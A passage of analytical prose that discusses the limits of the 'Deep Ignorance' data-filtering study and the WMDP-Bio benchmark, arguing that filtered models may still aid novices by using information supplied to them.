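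Even in biology, WMDP-Bio tests only whether a model can recognise facts, not whether it can design an experiment or help a novice carry one out. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weak for their size and had no training as assistants, so the results may not carry over to a model that can plan and use tools.

A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models did well. They argue that this adds little danger when the passage is easy to find, because a person could read it themselves. That argument is more reassuring for isolated facts than for a long project. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices had the whole internet and still often chose the wrong materials. A model that helped them select and combine what they found could therefore be useful even if it had learned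 none of that information in pretraining.
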